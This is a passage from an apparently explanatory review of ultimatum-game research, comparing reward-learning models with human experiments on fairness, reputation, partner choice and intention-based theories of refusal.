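With a sum of 6, an offer of 0 gets a credit of 6n, while offers of 2 and 3 get 12n each. The proposer comes to favour offers at or just below half, although an offer of 0 would earn the most. Proposers make this mistake because they add up the credits. Averaging them correctly would avoid it, but Vriend doubted that people with limited powers of reasoning would do so.

### The same responses from people and from computers

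Brenner and Vriend had no human responders for comparison. In a 2019 conference poster, *The Neural Mechanisms of Learning to Balance Fairness and Self-Interest*, Giffin, Lebreton and colleagues compared human responders with computer-generated lotteries that had identical response patterns. People learned faster and earned more against the lotteries, whereas a pure reward learner would have done equally well against both.

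Four years later, largely the same team published a fuller study, *Learning rules of engagement for social exchange within and between groups* (Rojek-Giffin, Lebreton and colleagues, 2023). They first asked 210 people which offers out of 20 units they would accept. Responders who already had money of their own accepted much lower offers, so the researchers varied this amount to create strict, middle and lenient groups. Then 420 proposers made repeated offers to members of the three groups, which they could tell apart only by a symbol. In some blocks the responder was a person who would receive the money. In others it was a computer that gave the same responses, and the proposers knew this.

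Proposers learned to offer less to the more lenient groups, as a payoff learner would, but they offered more to people than to computers. The first offer was about 0.7 units higher for people, and the average offer about 0.3 units higher. The effect is reliable but small, since 0.3 units is 1.5 per cent of the sum. Proposers in this experiment mostly responded to what the other side would accept, with a little extra generosity towards people.

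That generosity also affected what they learned. Someone who dislikes making a low offer seldom finds out that the other person would have accepted it. Afterwards, 364 participants estimated how likely each group was to accept various offers, and could earn money for accuracy. They thought people in the most lenient group were harder to satisfy than the computers that behaved identically.

Rojek-Giffin and colleagues compared two models of these choices, both of which have the proposer gradually infer each group's acceptance rates. The model that also included a dislike of unequal outcomes fitted much better. This supports adding a fairness preference, but it doesn't test Q-learning or Roth and Erev's rule, because neither model simply reinforced offers that had paid well.

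In brain scans of 49 participants, activity in the ventral striatum, a region involved in learning from reward, tracked how surprising it was that a responder accepted or refused. Its link with surprise about the payoff itself was weaker and not statistically significant. This is tentative evidence that proposers were learning what responders would accept, and not just how much each offer had earned.

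### Paying responders by rank

For a responder, it is harder to separate money from fairness, because a low offer is both a small payment and unequal treatment. Andreoni and Blanchard (2002), in *Testing Subgame Perfection Apart From Fairness in Ultimatum Games*, separated them by changing what players earned. They recruited 120 people, who made one decision a day for ten days on a website. Proposers chose an offer out of 100 tokens while responders chose a threshold. There were three versions:

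- In the standard game, players met a new partner each day and earned money from their own deal.
- In the round robin, each choice counted against all ten players in the other role, and players earned the average.
- In the tournament, players' scores were the same averages, but the money depended on their rank among the ten players in their own role. First place earned $5 and last place earned nothing.

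In the tournament, a greedy proposer takes no money from responders as a group, because the responders' prizes are fixed. Each responder does best by accepting every offer, and refusing a low one does not make the outcome fairer.

A pure payoff learner should lower its threshold in all three versions. In the standard game and the round robin, average thresholds stayed at about 20 per cent of the sum, with no downward trend. In the tournament, they were similar for the first five days but fell to about 10 per cent by the tenth, and at most 40 per cent of responders in any session reached a threshold of 0 or 1. Andreoni and Blanchard concluded that about half of the final threshold in the standard game was due to fairness and the rest to incomplete learning.

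But the tournament also made mistakes more expensive, which complicates this estimate. Suppose one proposer in ten offers 15 tokens. Refusing those offers costs a responder in the round robin an average of 1.5 tokens, or 7.5 cents. In the tournament, the same refusal could put the responder behind everyone who accepted, and each place was worth at least 50 cents. Roth and Erev had argued that responders learn slowly because refusing costs them so little. Some of the fall in thresholds may therefore come from ordinary payoff learning with a stronger incentive, in which case fairness accounts for less than half. Andreoni and Blanchard point out that the ranking may also have confused players and slowed their learning, which would make the estimate too low.

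The tournament's proposers behaved differently in its two sessions. In the first, their average offer had fallen to 19.8 per cent by the last day, compared with about 40 per cent in the other two versions. In the second, it was 49.8 per cent, although responders' average threshold was only 10.4 per cent. Andreoni and Blanchard attribute this to the second session's responders, whose thresholds varied much more, making the best offer harder to find. With only ten proposers in each session, chance could also have played a large part. Still, the second session shows that people can make nearly equal offers when fairness towards the responder gives them no reason to.

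### Longer play and fixed partners

People have little time to learn in ten rounds. In *Learning (not) to yield*, Avrahami, Güth and colleagues (2013) had 128 students in Jena play 100 rounds in fixed roles, in groups of four proposers and four responders who were randomly re-paired each round. The players count as strangers in this design, but each proposer met each responder about 25 times without knowing which one it was, so a responder who refused a low offer could hope to benefit later. Both players chose at the same time, and the proposer then saw the responder's threshold, as in Zheng and colleagues' main simulation.

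Play converged on equal splits. Out of 10 points, proposers offered 4.97 on average and responders demanded 4.79. About 60 per cent of choices were exactly half at the start, and this share rose during the first 50 rounds. However, the students did not begin at random. All had taken part in ultimatum experiments before, and 48 of the 128 chose an equal split throughout.

Avrahami and colleagues calculated each player's regret, mainly how much more the player could have earned, to see how one result affected the next choice. If a proposer offers 4 to a responder who demands 5, the deal fails. The proposer could have kept 5 by offering 5, and the responder could have had 4 by demanding less. If the proposer offers 5 to someone who would have accepted 3, the proposer regrets giving away an extra 2. Regret should therefore lead proposers to raise their offers after a refusal and lower them after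 being too generous.

Among the 80 players who varied their choices, the correlation between regret and the next change in choice was a little over 0.5 for proposers and just under 0.3 for responders. So proposers tended to offer more after a refusal. Roth and Erev's rule would not directly produce this response, because a failed deal leaves all its propensities unchanged. The proposers' behaviour looks more like direction learning, which depends on working out what a different offer would have earned.

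The correlations probably exaggerate how much people learned. If a proposer's offers varied at random around 5, an unusually low offer would be more likely to fail, and the next one would probably be higher even without learning.

In the last few rounds, responders lowered their demands sharply. Selfish responders who had been holding out for better offers would do the same, so this is good evidence that some of the insistence on equality was strategic. But a Q-learner of the kind Zheng and colleagues simulated would not have done this, because it has no information about when the game will end. The players had read in the instructions that there would be 100 rounds, and some evidently planned for it. Few proposers took advantage of the lower demands.

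Play between two fixed partners is even closer to the Q-learning model, and it led to more conflict. Tilman Slembeck ran a repeated ultimatum game with fixed opponents in 1999. In *Learning (Not) To Yield*, the working paper on the Jena experiment, Avrahami, Güth and colleagues (2010) describe the conflict rates in his game as "outrageous" and say they knew of no other experiment of this kind. They suggest that both sides try to look tough early on, so the proposer keeps making low offers and the responder keeps refusing them, each hoping the other will give in.

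The earlier calculations of how long each side can hold out showed that a patient reward maximiser has a reason to behave like this. So conflict is evidence against the idea that two selfish people with a fixed partner will quickly settle on an equal split, but not against reward maximisation itself. The Q-learners also had many failed deals before they settled, but no laboratory experiment could last long enough to show whether people would settle in the same way.

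*Equal status in Ultimatum Games promotes rational sharing* (2018) reports an experiment that gave each player a fixed set of neighbours instead of a single partner. Offers were fairer than when anyone could meet anyone, even though responders kept their acceptance thresholds low and roughly constant. Proposers increasingly chose the offer that would earn them the most, and with several neighbours to satisfy, that offer often equalled the highest threshold among them. Proposers were seeking payoffs, but the process differs from the Q-learning model, where a responder has to refuse before offers improve. Many proposers also offered slightly more than this amount, which the paper explains with a reinforcement learning model.

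### Learning another person's standard of fairness

People can also learn when to refuse by finding out what someone else considers fair. *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught through learning of others’ preferences* (Zhang, FeldmanHall and colleagues, 2025) studied this in two online experiments with 200 people each. Participants first responded to offers of about 10 to 90 per cent of the sum. They then accepted or refused offers on behalf of another receiver, the Teacher, and saw after each decision what the Teacher would have preferred. Finally, they responded to offers for themselves again.

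Half the participants had a Teacher who usually wanted to refuse only offers that gave the Teacher too little. The other half had a Teacher who also wanted to refuse offers that gave the Teacher too much. People rarely refuse such generous offers, because they would give up most of the money.

The participants' decisions for the Teacher did not affect their own pay, so someone who learned only from personal earnings would have had no reason to change. But participants whose Teacher refused generous offers came to refuse more of them too. Their refusal rate rose about 15 percentage points more for 90 per cent offers, and about 10 points more for 70 per cent offers, than the rate among participants whose Teacher accepted generous offers.

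Zhang and colleagues then compared models of how participants had learned to decide for the Teacher. In the simple reinforcement models, participants learned separately whether to accept or refuse each type of offer. In the best-fitting model, they inferred how much the Teacher disliked getting less than the proposer and how much the Teacher disliked getting more. This model also fitted better than a reinforcement model that could generalise between similar offers. Even a model with fixed preferences and no learning fitted better than the simple reinforcement models.

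The second experiment tested this by giving no feedback on the most unequal offers. Participants who had learned that the Teacher refused 70 per cent offers became more likely to refuse 90 per cent offers too, both for the Teacher and for themselves. A learner that treats each offer separately could not have made this change without feedback on the 90 per cent offers.

These reinforcement models learned from the Teacher's feedback, not from money, so their poor fit is weak evidence about whether people can learn fairness from their own payoffs. The experiments also had no group without a Teacher or with a Teacher indifferent to inequality. Some of the difference may therefore come from participants who learned from the other Teacher to accept generous offers.

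## Reputation and the choice of partner

When strangers bargain, refusing an offer mostly benefits someone else. *The nature of human altruism* (Fehr and Fischbacher, 2003) reports an experiment in which ten proposers met a different responder in each of ten rounds. After a refusal, proposers raised their next offer by 7 per cent of the sum being divided, which benefited the next responder rather than the one who had refused.

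Outside the laboratory, people who refuse bad terms can often recover some of what they give up. They may find a better partner, or others may hear of the refusal and treat them better. Either possibility gives a selfish responder a reason to refuse a bad offer, even from someone they will never meet again.

### What a clean record is worth

Suppose that proposers normally offer one half, but one of them offers a responder a smaller share, l. If the responder accepts, a fraction w of later proposers find out and also offer only l. Accepting brings l now and costs the responder w(0.5 − l) on average in every later round. Refusing is therefore better when

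wγ(0.5 − l)/(1 − γ) > l

which rearranges to

γ > l/[l + w(0.5 − l)]

The table gives the discount factor that a responder needs for refusal to pay.

| Share of later proposers who find out | Offer of 0.1 | Offer of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Half | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| One in ten | 0.71 | 0.94 |

If everyone finds out, the condition is γ > 2l, the same as for a fixed partner who gives in after one refusal. A public record can therefore replace a fixed partner, but a responder needs more patience when fewer people find out.

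This calculation assumes that proposers normally offer half. Nowak, Page and Sigmund (2000) asked in *Fairness Versus Reason in the Ultimatum Game* whether such a custom could become established and last.

### Low, soft and fair players

Their simplest model has two possible offers, a high one, h, and a low one, l, both below one half. Each player is equally likely to propose or respond. Three strategies matter:

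- Low players offer l and accept l.
- Soft players offer h but would accept l.
- Fair players offer h and refuse l.

A fourth strategy, offering l but refusing it, always dies out. The others spread or shrink according to the replicator equation.

Without information about past behaviour, low players eventually take over. Soft and fair players earn the same as long as everyone offers h, so chance can replace fair players with soft ones. With h at 0.4 and l at 0.1, low offers earn more than offers of h once more than two-thirds of players accept them (0.6 divided by 0.9), and low players then spread.

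Now suppose that proposers who usually offer h sometimes learn that a responder accepts less, and reduce their offer. Nowak and colleagues write a for the average reduction. With a at 0.05, a player who meets an opponent once in each role earns these totals:

| Player | Against a low player | Against a soft player | Against a fair player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.00 | 1.25 | 0.35 |
| Soft | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
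| Fair | 0.65 | 1.05 | 1.00 |

Fair players now earn 0.05 more than soft players against anyone who makes high offers, because those proposers don't reduce their offers to fair players. They earn 0.10 less against low players, whose offers they refuse. Fair players therefore do better than soft ones as long as low players make up less than a third of the population, or less than a/(a + l) in general.

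In a population of only fair and low players, let x be the share of fair players. A fair player earns (1 − h + a)(1 − x) + x, and a low player earns (1 − x) + (h − a)x. Fair players earn more when

x > h − a

In this example, fair players take over if they start above 35 per cent of the population and die out if they start below it. Without any information, the threshold would be 40 per cent, so a little information hardly changes the direct contest between fair and low players. Its main effect is to stop soft players from replacing fair ones, which would allow low offers to spread.

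Even a very small a has this effect, as Nowak and colleagues emphasise, but only when nearly everyone makes high offers. With a at 0.001, fair players do better than soft ones only if fewer than 1 per cent of players are low. Information is also not enough to make a population fair if nearly everyone starts low. To explain how such a population becomes fair, Nowak and colleagues rely on random changes in strategy, which favour the fair outcome in the long run because fair players can take over from a wider range of starting points.

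### Why reputation stops at one half

Nowak and colleagues then simulated 100 players who could choose any offer and any threshold between 0 and 1. In each generation, players took each role about 50 times. A proposer made their usual offer or the lowest offer they knew the responder had accepted, whichever was smaller. One time in ten, the proposer offered slightly less to test whether the responder would accept it. A fraction w of the population heard about each accepted deal. Players left offspring in proportion to their earnings, and the offspring inherited their strategies with small random changes.

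When nobody heard about past deals, offers and thresholds stayed close to zero. As w increased, both approached one half, with thresholds slightly below offers. More rounds per generation also made play fairer, because a responder had more to lose from a bad record.

The model explains high offers better than equal ones. Nowak and colleagues allowed only strategies in which a player's offer and threshold add up to no more than 1. An offer succeeds only if it is at least as high as the responder's threshold, so under this rule thresholds can't settle above one half. In a footnote, they acknowledge that without the rule, very good information would push offers towards the whole sum. A proposer who knows exactly what a responder will accept has to meet that demand or get nothing, so the responder in effect sets the offer.

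The modellers justify the rule by assuming that players do not consider the proposer's role worse than the responder's, and so want at least as much for themselves when proposing as when responding. In *Evolution of equal division among unequal partners*, Debove, Baumard and André (2015) call this assumption arbitrary and argue that it alone keeps offers from rising above 50 per cent. The criticism is fair, because although reputation gives responders bargaining power, the rule determines how much of the sum they can get in this model.

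### Responders with a visible past

Fehr and Fischbacher tested whether people use a reputation in this way. Players divided 10 units of money in two series of ten games, and every proposer met a new responder in each game. Before each game, responders stated the smallest amount they would accept. Only one series let proposers see how the responder had behaved in earlier games. Some players played that series first, and others played it second.

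Responders who began without a visible record had an average threshold of about 3 units. When their records became visible in the eleventh game, the average immediately rose to more than 4, and proposers had to raise their offers. For responders who played in the opposite order, thresholds fell as soon as their records were hidden. Of the 94 responders, 82 per cent had a higher average threshold when proposers could see their record, and most of the others hardly changed theirs.

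A player who learns only from payoffs needs time to discover that refusing brings better offers. These responders changed too quickly for that, so they evidently understood the benefit in advance or had learned it elsewhere. Most of the threshold did not depend on reputation, however, since responders already demanded 3 units without a visible record, and having one added a little over 1 unit.

Fehr and Fischbacher describe a similar result from a game in which one player can help another at a cost. Players helped 37 per cent of the time when they could not gain a reputation and 74 per cent of the time when they could. Fehr and Fischbacher conclude that people have both selfish and unselfish motives, and that the selfish ones add to generosity or punishment when others are watching.

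### Leaving for a better partner

A responder who refuses an offer in the standard game gets nothing, but in ordinary life the same person might find another partner. In *A mutualistic approach to morality*, Baumard, André and Sperber (2013) use this freedom to choose partners to explain how human fairness evolved. The mechanism differs from a reputation for toughness because a responder can benefit from leaving even if nobody hears about it.

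Suppose two players meet and chance decides who proposes. If the responder refuses, both look for new partners, and chance assigns the roles again. A deal splits a sum of 1, and each player is equally likely to have either role, so an encounter is worth one half on average. Let γ be the weight a player gives to the next encounter, after allowing for the loss from waiting. A responder should accept any offer of at least γ/2, and a selfish proposer offers exactly that. The offer is 0.25 when γ is 0.5 and 0.45 when γ is 0.9, and it approaches one half as the loss from waiting approaches zero. Debove and colleagues credit this result to a 2011 model by André and Baumard.

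The equal split here depends on roles being assigned at random, but not on a short list of offers or a restriction on thresholds. If responders always remained responders, their next encounter would be worth only the next proposer's offer. They would accept slightly less than that to avoid waiting, so every proposer could offer slightly less, and offers would fall towards zero.

In reality, some people have more power than others wherever they go. Debove and colleagues therefore divided their population into strong and weak players. In the most unequal version, the strong player always proposes when the two types meet, while two players of the same type have equal chances of proposing. Suppose that half the population is weak, and let W be the average value of an encounter to a weak player. Half the time, a weak player meets a strong one, who offers only γW, the least that the weak player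 will accept. The rest of the time, the weak player meets another weak player and earns one half on average. So

W = γW/2 + 1/4

which gives W = 1/(4 − 2γ). The strong player's offer, γW, is 0.17 when γ is 0.5, 0.41 when γ is 0.9 and 0.49 when γ is 0.99. Weak players can demand nearly half from strong ones if they can cheaply wait for another weak player.

Debove and colleagues' simulations gave the same pattern. Players started by offering nothing and accepting anything. When finding a new partner took little time compared with the length of a partnership, strong players' offers to weak ones rose to nearly half, even when only 5 per cent of the population was weak, and in populations as small as 50. When finding a partner took a long time, offers to weak players stayed very low. If 5 per cent of players are weak, the same calculation gives an offer of 0.42 when γ is 0.99, but only 0.16 when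 γ is 0.9, so a small weak minority gets offers near half only when players lose very little by waiting.

The model also assumes that strong players can't stop weak ones from leaving or from dealing with each other. Debove and colleagues acknowledge that fairness could not evolve if the strong could force others to interact with them.

### When leaving produces unequal shares

If people demand what they could earn elsewhere, those with better prospects should get more. Debove, Baumard and André (2017), in *On the evolutionary origins of equity*, simulated partners who produce the resource they divide. Low producers contribute 1 unit and high producers contribute 2. Each player knows what share a potential partner gives, and can accept the offer or keep looking.

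Two high producers make 4 units, or an average of 2 each. Two low producers make 2 units, or an average of 1 each. A high producer and a low producer make 3. The high producer will not accept less than 2 and the low producer will not accept less than 1, so they can only split the output 2 to 1. In the simulations, high producers received about 66 per cent of the output in mixed pairs, and players with equal productivity split it equally. Shares again stayed low when changing partners was costly.

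The division is exact only because the two players' demands add up to everything they produce. If a mixed pair produced 3.6 units instead of 3 and nothing else changed, their demands would leave 0.6 units to bargain over. Being able to leave would guarantee each player a minimum but would not determine how they should divide the rest.

The proportional rule may help explain why proposers offered only about a third of the money when Güth and Tietz auctioned the roles. Proposers had paid about twice as much as responders, so a split in proportion to the payments would give the responder about a third. This is suggestive at most, because the payments did not produce the money, and people who bid high for the proposer's role may already have planned to keep more.

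Debove, André and Baumard (2015), in *Partner choice creates fairness in humans*, combined an experiment with simulations and a mathematical model. They point out that in earlier experiments, competition to be chosen had made people too generous or too selfish to split equally. All three methods supported the conclusion that partner choice produces fairness only when people have equally good alternatives. The result for strong and weak players fits this condition, because when players lose nothing by waiting, both types can expect half from another partner.

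Other experiments suggest that being fair can make someone a more attractive partner, but so can being rich or productive, so partner choice can both reward fairness and increase inequality. Raihani and Barclay (2016), in *Exploring the trade-off between quality and fairness in human partner choice*, had people choose between partners who differed in wealth and in how fairly they shared money. Choosers usually preferred the richer of two equally fair partners, but they preferred a poor, fair partner to a rich, stingy one. Stallen, Snijder and colleagues (2023), in *Partner choice and cooperation in social dilemmas can increase resource inequality*, gave 336 people different amounts of money and different abilities to create value for a group. As the title indicates, letting such people choose their partners can widen the gap between them.

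### Do old habits explain anonymous refusals?

Neither reputation nor partner choice operates in the standard experiment. The responder is anonymous, leaves no record and can't switch to another proposer, yet still refuses low offers. In some experiments, even the experimenter can't see who made which choice.

The usual reply is that people bring to the laboratory a disposition that served them well elsewhere. Nowak and colleagues suggest that players may not fully grasp that they will interact only once, because they are used to repeated dealings. Binmore argues similarly from everyday bargaining habits. In their 2017 paper, Debove and colleagues give an evolutionary version, in which competition for partners favoured people with a genuine sense of fairness. Such people care about fairness rather than calculating what a fair reputation will bring them, and this concern spread because it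 benefited them on average. Debove and colleagues allow that the disposition might instead have spread culturally, and accept that present evidence is not enough to tell which happened.

Fehr and Fischbacher dispute the idea that people behave in anonymous games as if their reputation were at stake. Responders in their experiment lowered their thresholds as soon as their records disappeared, so these responders clearly understood when their reputation mattered. Fehr and Fischbacher also argue that our ancestors often dealt with people they were unlikely to meet again, and had good reason to recognise those occasions. People's skill at detecting cheats suggests that cheating was a persistent problem. People should then have evolved to adjust their behaviour to the chance of future dealings, rather than to generally overestimate that chance.

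Their experiment is strong evidence that people can tell an anonymous encounter from a public one, but much weaker evidence against a habit that adjusts only partly to the difference. Someone who had learned to guard a reputation might well demand more when watched and still demand something when not.

Such a person might also doubt the experimenter's promise of anonymity, and a small doubt can justify refusing a very low offer. Suppose that proposers normally offer 4 units out of 10, and that a responder expects ten more games after this one. If later proposers learned that the responder had accepted 1 unit and offered the same, the responder would lose 3 units in each game, or 30 in all. Refusing is worthwhile if the chance of this is more than 1 in 30. For an offer of 3 units, the loss would be only 10, and the chance would have to exceed 30 per cent. Only considerable doubt could therefore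 explain the threshold of about 3 that Fehr and Fischbacher found without visible records, unless people imagine many more than ten later dealings. Conscious suspicion seems an unlikely explanation for players who had been told exactly how the game worked, though an automatic habit remains possible.

Cooper and Dutcher found that responders became more likely to refuse low offers as they gained experience with strangers, whereas a misplaced habit should weaken with such experience. Binmore could answer that a few rounds are not enough to unlearn the habit. This answer protects his argument but makes it hard to test, since the same refusals would occur if people simply disliked unfair treatment. The two explanations are also compatible, since people may dislike unfair treatment because of the benefits of a good reputation.

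### What the reputation models add from outside

Zheng and colleagues count reputation among the exogenous factors, but a responder who refuses 0.3 today to get 0.5 from others tomorrow is maximising reward in the sense used here. The players in Nowak and colleagues' model gain nothing from equality itself. Individual players in that model don't learn or plan, but payoffs alone determine which strategies spread. The same is true of the partner-choice models.

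The learning programs in *Decoding fairness* also rely on a kind of reputation, because a single proposer sees the responder's last threshold. When the same group later hid this threshold from the proposer, equal splits disappeared, much as fair play disappeared in Nowak and colleagues' simulation when nobody heard about earlier deals. Players in both the "endogenous" and "exogenous" models pursue only payoff, so the models differ mainly in how many proposers can see the responder's record.

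In a reputation account, the modellers set the arrangement that makes refusing profitable. Nowak and colleagues choose how many people hear about a deal and restrict the strategies that players may use. Debove and colleagues choose how quickly players find new partners and who proposes, and in the 2017 model they assume that everyone knows how generous a potential partner is. Zheng and colleagues similarly give each learner a fixed partner and let it see the last round. Payoffs explain how selfish players behave under these arrangements, but not how the arrangements came about.

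Accurate information is the hardest of these to take for granted. Fehr and Fischbacher point out that people can lie about each other, and ask what keeps reputations close to the truth. A responder who accepted a low offer would like to hide it, and a proposer might gain by claiming that the responder accepted even less. In Nowak and colleagues' model, news of a deal spreads automatically and is always true, so no player has to decide whether to report it honestly.

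## Rejection as punishment, and preferences for fairness

In a single encounter, refusing a low offer is costly punishment that brings the responder no money later. When the offer is 2 units out of 10, the proposer loses 4 units for each unit the responder gives up. That loss is 9 units when the offer is 1 and 1.5 when it is 4. Punishment is therefore cheapest when the offer is lowest, which fits the fall in refusals as offers rise. But someone who wanted only money would not punish, however little it cost, so several theories include another motive for punishing.

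### A dislike of unequal outcomes

The best-known theory comes from two economists. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, assumed that some people dislike unequal outcomes, especially when they are the ones who get less. Write x for a player's own payoff and y for the other player's. The player's utility, or how much he or she values the outcome, is

U = x − a × max(y − x, 0) − b × max(x − y, 0)

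The number a measures how much the player dislikes being behind, and b how much the player dislikes being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that b is at least 0, less than 1 and no greater than a. They thought it implausible that b could equal 1, because such a player would throw away a dollar just to reduce a lead. They set no upper limit on a. A player with both numbers at 0 cares only about money.

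Suppose a proposer offers a share s below one half. Accepting puts the responder 1 − 2s behind, so it is worth s − a(1 − 2s). Refusing leaves both players with nothing and is worth 0. The responder therefore accepts when

s ≥ a/(1 + 2a)

When a is 1, the threshold is one third. It rises with a but never reaches one half, so every responder accepts an equal split. Equivalently, a responder refuses an offer if the proposer would lose more than (1 + a)/a units for each unit the responder gives up. This ratio is 2 when a is 1 and 1.25 when a is 4.

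A proposer with b above 0.5 prefers sharing to keeping more, and so offers half. Other proposers want to offer only enough to be accepted, but they don't know which kind of responder they face. Fehr and Schmidt assumed four kinds. The last column shows what a selfish proposer earns on average by offering each kind's threshold.

| Share of responders | a | Threshold | Proposer's average earnings |
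|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 30% | 0.5 | 1/4 | 0.45 |
| 30% | 1 | 1/3 | 0.60 |
| 10% | 4 | 4/9 | 0.56 |

A selfish proposer does best by offering a third, even though three in ten responders would accept anything. Fehr and Schmidt also assumed that 40 per cent of people have b = 0.6 and so offer half. They chose the proportion of each type of person to match behaviour in the ultimatum game, so the theory has to be tested by applying the same function to other games.

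In the market game, several buyers bid for one object, and the seller ends up with nearly everything. Reward maximisation predicts this result, but Fehr and Schmidt proved that the price should be just as extreme however much the buyers dislike inequality. A buyer who bids low can't make the outcome equal, because someone else will win, so even an envious buyer would rather win.

Güth, Marchand and Rullière reversed the competition in a 1997 experiment. One proposer made an offer to several responders, and chance picked one of those willing to accept it. By the fifth and last round, 71 per cent of responders had a threshold of zero, and the average offer had fallen to 15 per cent of the sum. A responder who refuses a low offer doesn't produce equality if another accepts it. With five responders and the shares in the table, the chance that at least one would accept any offer is 1 − 0.7⁵, or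 83 per cent.

Payoff learners would probably reach the same outcome eventually. Proposers have no reason to raise low offers that someone always accepts, and responders who demand more then earn nothing. But thresholds collapsed within five rounds here, whereas they hardly moved over ten days in Andreoni and Blanchard's standard game. A responder also loses less on average by refusing a given offer when another responder might have been randomly chosen anyway, so payoffs alone would not obviously make people learn faster. The speed of the change therefore favours the preference account.

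The function does worse in the best-shot game. Accepting $0.42 while the other player gets $3.70 is worth 0.42 − 3.28a, which is negative for anyone whose a is above 0.13. Under Fehr and Schmidt's distribution of a, 70 per cent of second players should have preferred to provide nothing, yet their most common choice was to provide the four units. The function also doesn't explain the effect of high stakes. Multiplying the sum by 25 multiplies every term by 25, so the smallest share a responder should accept stays the same. But Slovak responders refused offers just below 40 per cent much less often when the sum was large.

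### Giving when nobody can refuse

In 1994, Forsythe and three colleagues compared the ultimatum game with the dictator game, in which the recipient cannot refuse. About 20 per cent of dictators gave nothing, 60 per cent gave something but less than half, and 20 per cent gave half. In the ultimatum games, 82 per cent of proposers offered between 40 and 50 per cent, and none offered less than 20 per cent. *The Economics of Fairness, Reciprocity and Altruism* (Fehr and Schmidt, 2006), a survey, reports that dictators in later experiments gave between 10 and 25 per cent on average.

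A pure reward learner could reproduce the gap between the two games, since it would find that low offers are often rejected in the ultimatum game and never in the dictator game, but not the gifts, because every unit given away lowers the dictator's payoff. A learner might bring a habit of offering half from ordinary bargaining, but it would learn to stop with practice as a dictator.

Fehr and Schmidt's function also doesn't fully fit these results. It predicts that a dictator with b above 0.5 will give half and everyone else will give nothing, yet most of Forsythe's dictators gave an amount in between. Fehr and Schmidt suggested that each further unit of advantage may bother people more than the last, which would make intermediate gifts possible. The function also predicts that the 40 per cent of people with a b of 0.6 will give half. Forsythe and colleagues found half that many, although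 James Andreoni and John Miller found about 40 per cent in another study. Some dictators may also give because they follow a rule about sharing, not because they dislike being ahead.

### What the proposer could have done

People may care less about an unequal outcome than about the other player's intentions. The economist Matthew Rabin built this idea into a model in 1993. His players want to be kind to those who mean them well and to hurt those who mean them harm. They judge an action by comparing what it gives them with an equitable payoff. Their utility therefore depends on both the money and what they believe the other player intended.

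Rabin's model covers only two players who move at the same time. Armin Falk and Urs Fischbacher later developed a version for games in which one player moves first. In simplified form, the responder's utility is

U = own payoff + ρ × kindness × response

Here ρ measures how strongly the responder reciprocates. Kindness is negative after an unkind offer, and response is negative when the responder lowers the proposer's payoff, so hurting an unkind proposer adds to the responder's utility. An unequal offer counts as less unkind if the proposer had no reasonable alternative.

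Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, tested whether alternatives matter. Proposers could offer 2 units out of 10 or choose one other division, which varied between games. The offer of 2 was the same each time, but responders' refusals were not:

| Other division available (proposer, responder) | Refusals of the offer of 2 |
|---|---|
| 5, 5 | 44% |
| 2, 8 | 27% |
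| None, since both options were 8, 2 | 18% |
| 10, 0 | 9% |

Fehr and Schmidt's function predicts the same refusal rate in every row, because accepting is always worth 2 − 6a. The intention models explain the differences better. Offering 2 is mean when an equal split is available, but almost generous when the alternative is to offer nothing. But intentions can't be the whole explanation, since 18 per cent of responders refused even when the proposer had no choice.

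The pattern also fits what a selfish person might have learned from repeated bargaining. When the alternative is 5, 5, a refusal may persuade the proposer to switch, which would gain the responder 3 units a round. A switch to 2, 8 would gain the responder even more, but it would lose the proposer 6 units, so the proposer should take longer to persuade. With no alternative, refusing gains the responder nothing, and a switch to 10, 0 would leave the responder worse off. A reward learner that could see the alternatives might therefore learn to refuse more often in some games than in others, in roughly the order observed. But it should stop refusing altogether in the last two games, and some people refused in them.

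In Sally Blount's 1995 experiment, the proposer made the offer in one version and a random device made it in another, and responders knew which. Their average threshold was about $2.90 out of $10 when the proposer chose and about $1.20 when the device did. In Fehr and Schmidt's function, thresholds of 0.29 and 0.12 imply values of about 0.69 and 0.16 for the parameter a. If this parameter measured only a dislike of being behind, it should not depend on who made the offer.

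Again, someone refusing offers for future gain would behave similarly, since a random device can't be influenced. The refusals that remained in the random version are harder to explain by either future gain or intentions, and a dislike of inequality explains them more naturally.

Fehr and Schmidt anticipated part of this problem by suggesting that a and b might represent a reaction to intentions, which people usually infer from how unequal an offer is. On this reading, a and b should stay constant across games in which proposers choose deliberately. That accounts for Blount's result but not for the games of Falk and colleagues, where refusals varied even when proposers had a real choice. However, Fehr and Schmidt also cite two studies by Gary Bolton and others that found no evidence that intentions matter.

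### Refusals that hurt only the responder

Responders might also refuse offers because they don't want to look weak or greedy to the experimenter. Bolton and Rami Zwick tested this in 1995 by hiding individual choices from the experimenter. They also ran an impunity game, in which a responder who refused lost the offer but the proposer still kept the rest. Hiding choices had much less effect than removing the power to punish. In the impunity game, nearly all proposers made the selfish offer and responders accepted it. This suggests that responders in the ordinary game refuse offers because doing so lowers the proposer's payoff.

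Yamagishi and colleagues (2009), in *The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment*, found instead that 30 to 40 per cent of responders refused unfair offers in the impunity game, compared with 60 to 70 per cent in the ordinary game. A similar share refused in the impunity game even when the proposer would never learn of it, so these responders weren't sending a message either.

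None of the theories so far explains this. A reward learner would accept, because refusing earns nothing and can't influence anyone. Someone who dislikes inequality should also accept. If the offer is 2 out of 10, accepting is worth 2 − 6a, while refusing leaves the responder 8 behind and is worth −8a, which is lower for every possible a. A refusal also can't punish bad intentions if it doesn't hurt the proposer.

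The title of Yamagishi and colleagues' paper suggests an emotional commitment, meaning a disposition to refuse insulting terms without considering what refusing will achieve. As with a habit of guarding one's reputation, reward could explain how this disposition arose but not the refusal itself.

It is unclear how common these refusals are. *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers* describes an experiment that measured responders' brain and facial muscle activity in both games. Refusals were minimal in the impunity game, and the paper concludes that preferences about outcomes matter more than emotions. Even in Yamagishi and colleagues' data, responders refused roughly half as often when they could no longer hurt the proposer.

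In 2020, Ardavan Nobandegani, Camille Destais and Thomas Shultz proposed another account that keeps maximisation, a "resource-rational" model in which responders make the best use of limited mental effort. Responders imagine only a few possible outcomes, and they judge an offer partly by what they had expected. If only money counts, limited thinking can't produce refusals by itself. Accepting a positive offer always brings more than refusing it, so even a responder who imagines a single outcome should accept. Refusals in the model therefore depend on the expectation, which can make a low offer feel like a loss, and the model still needs an explanation of why people expect fair offers.

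### Spite

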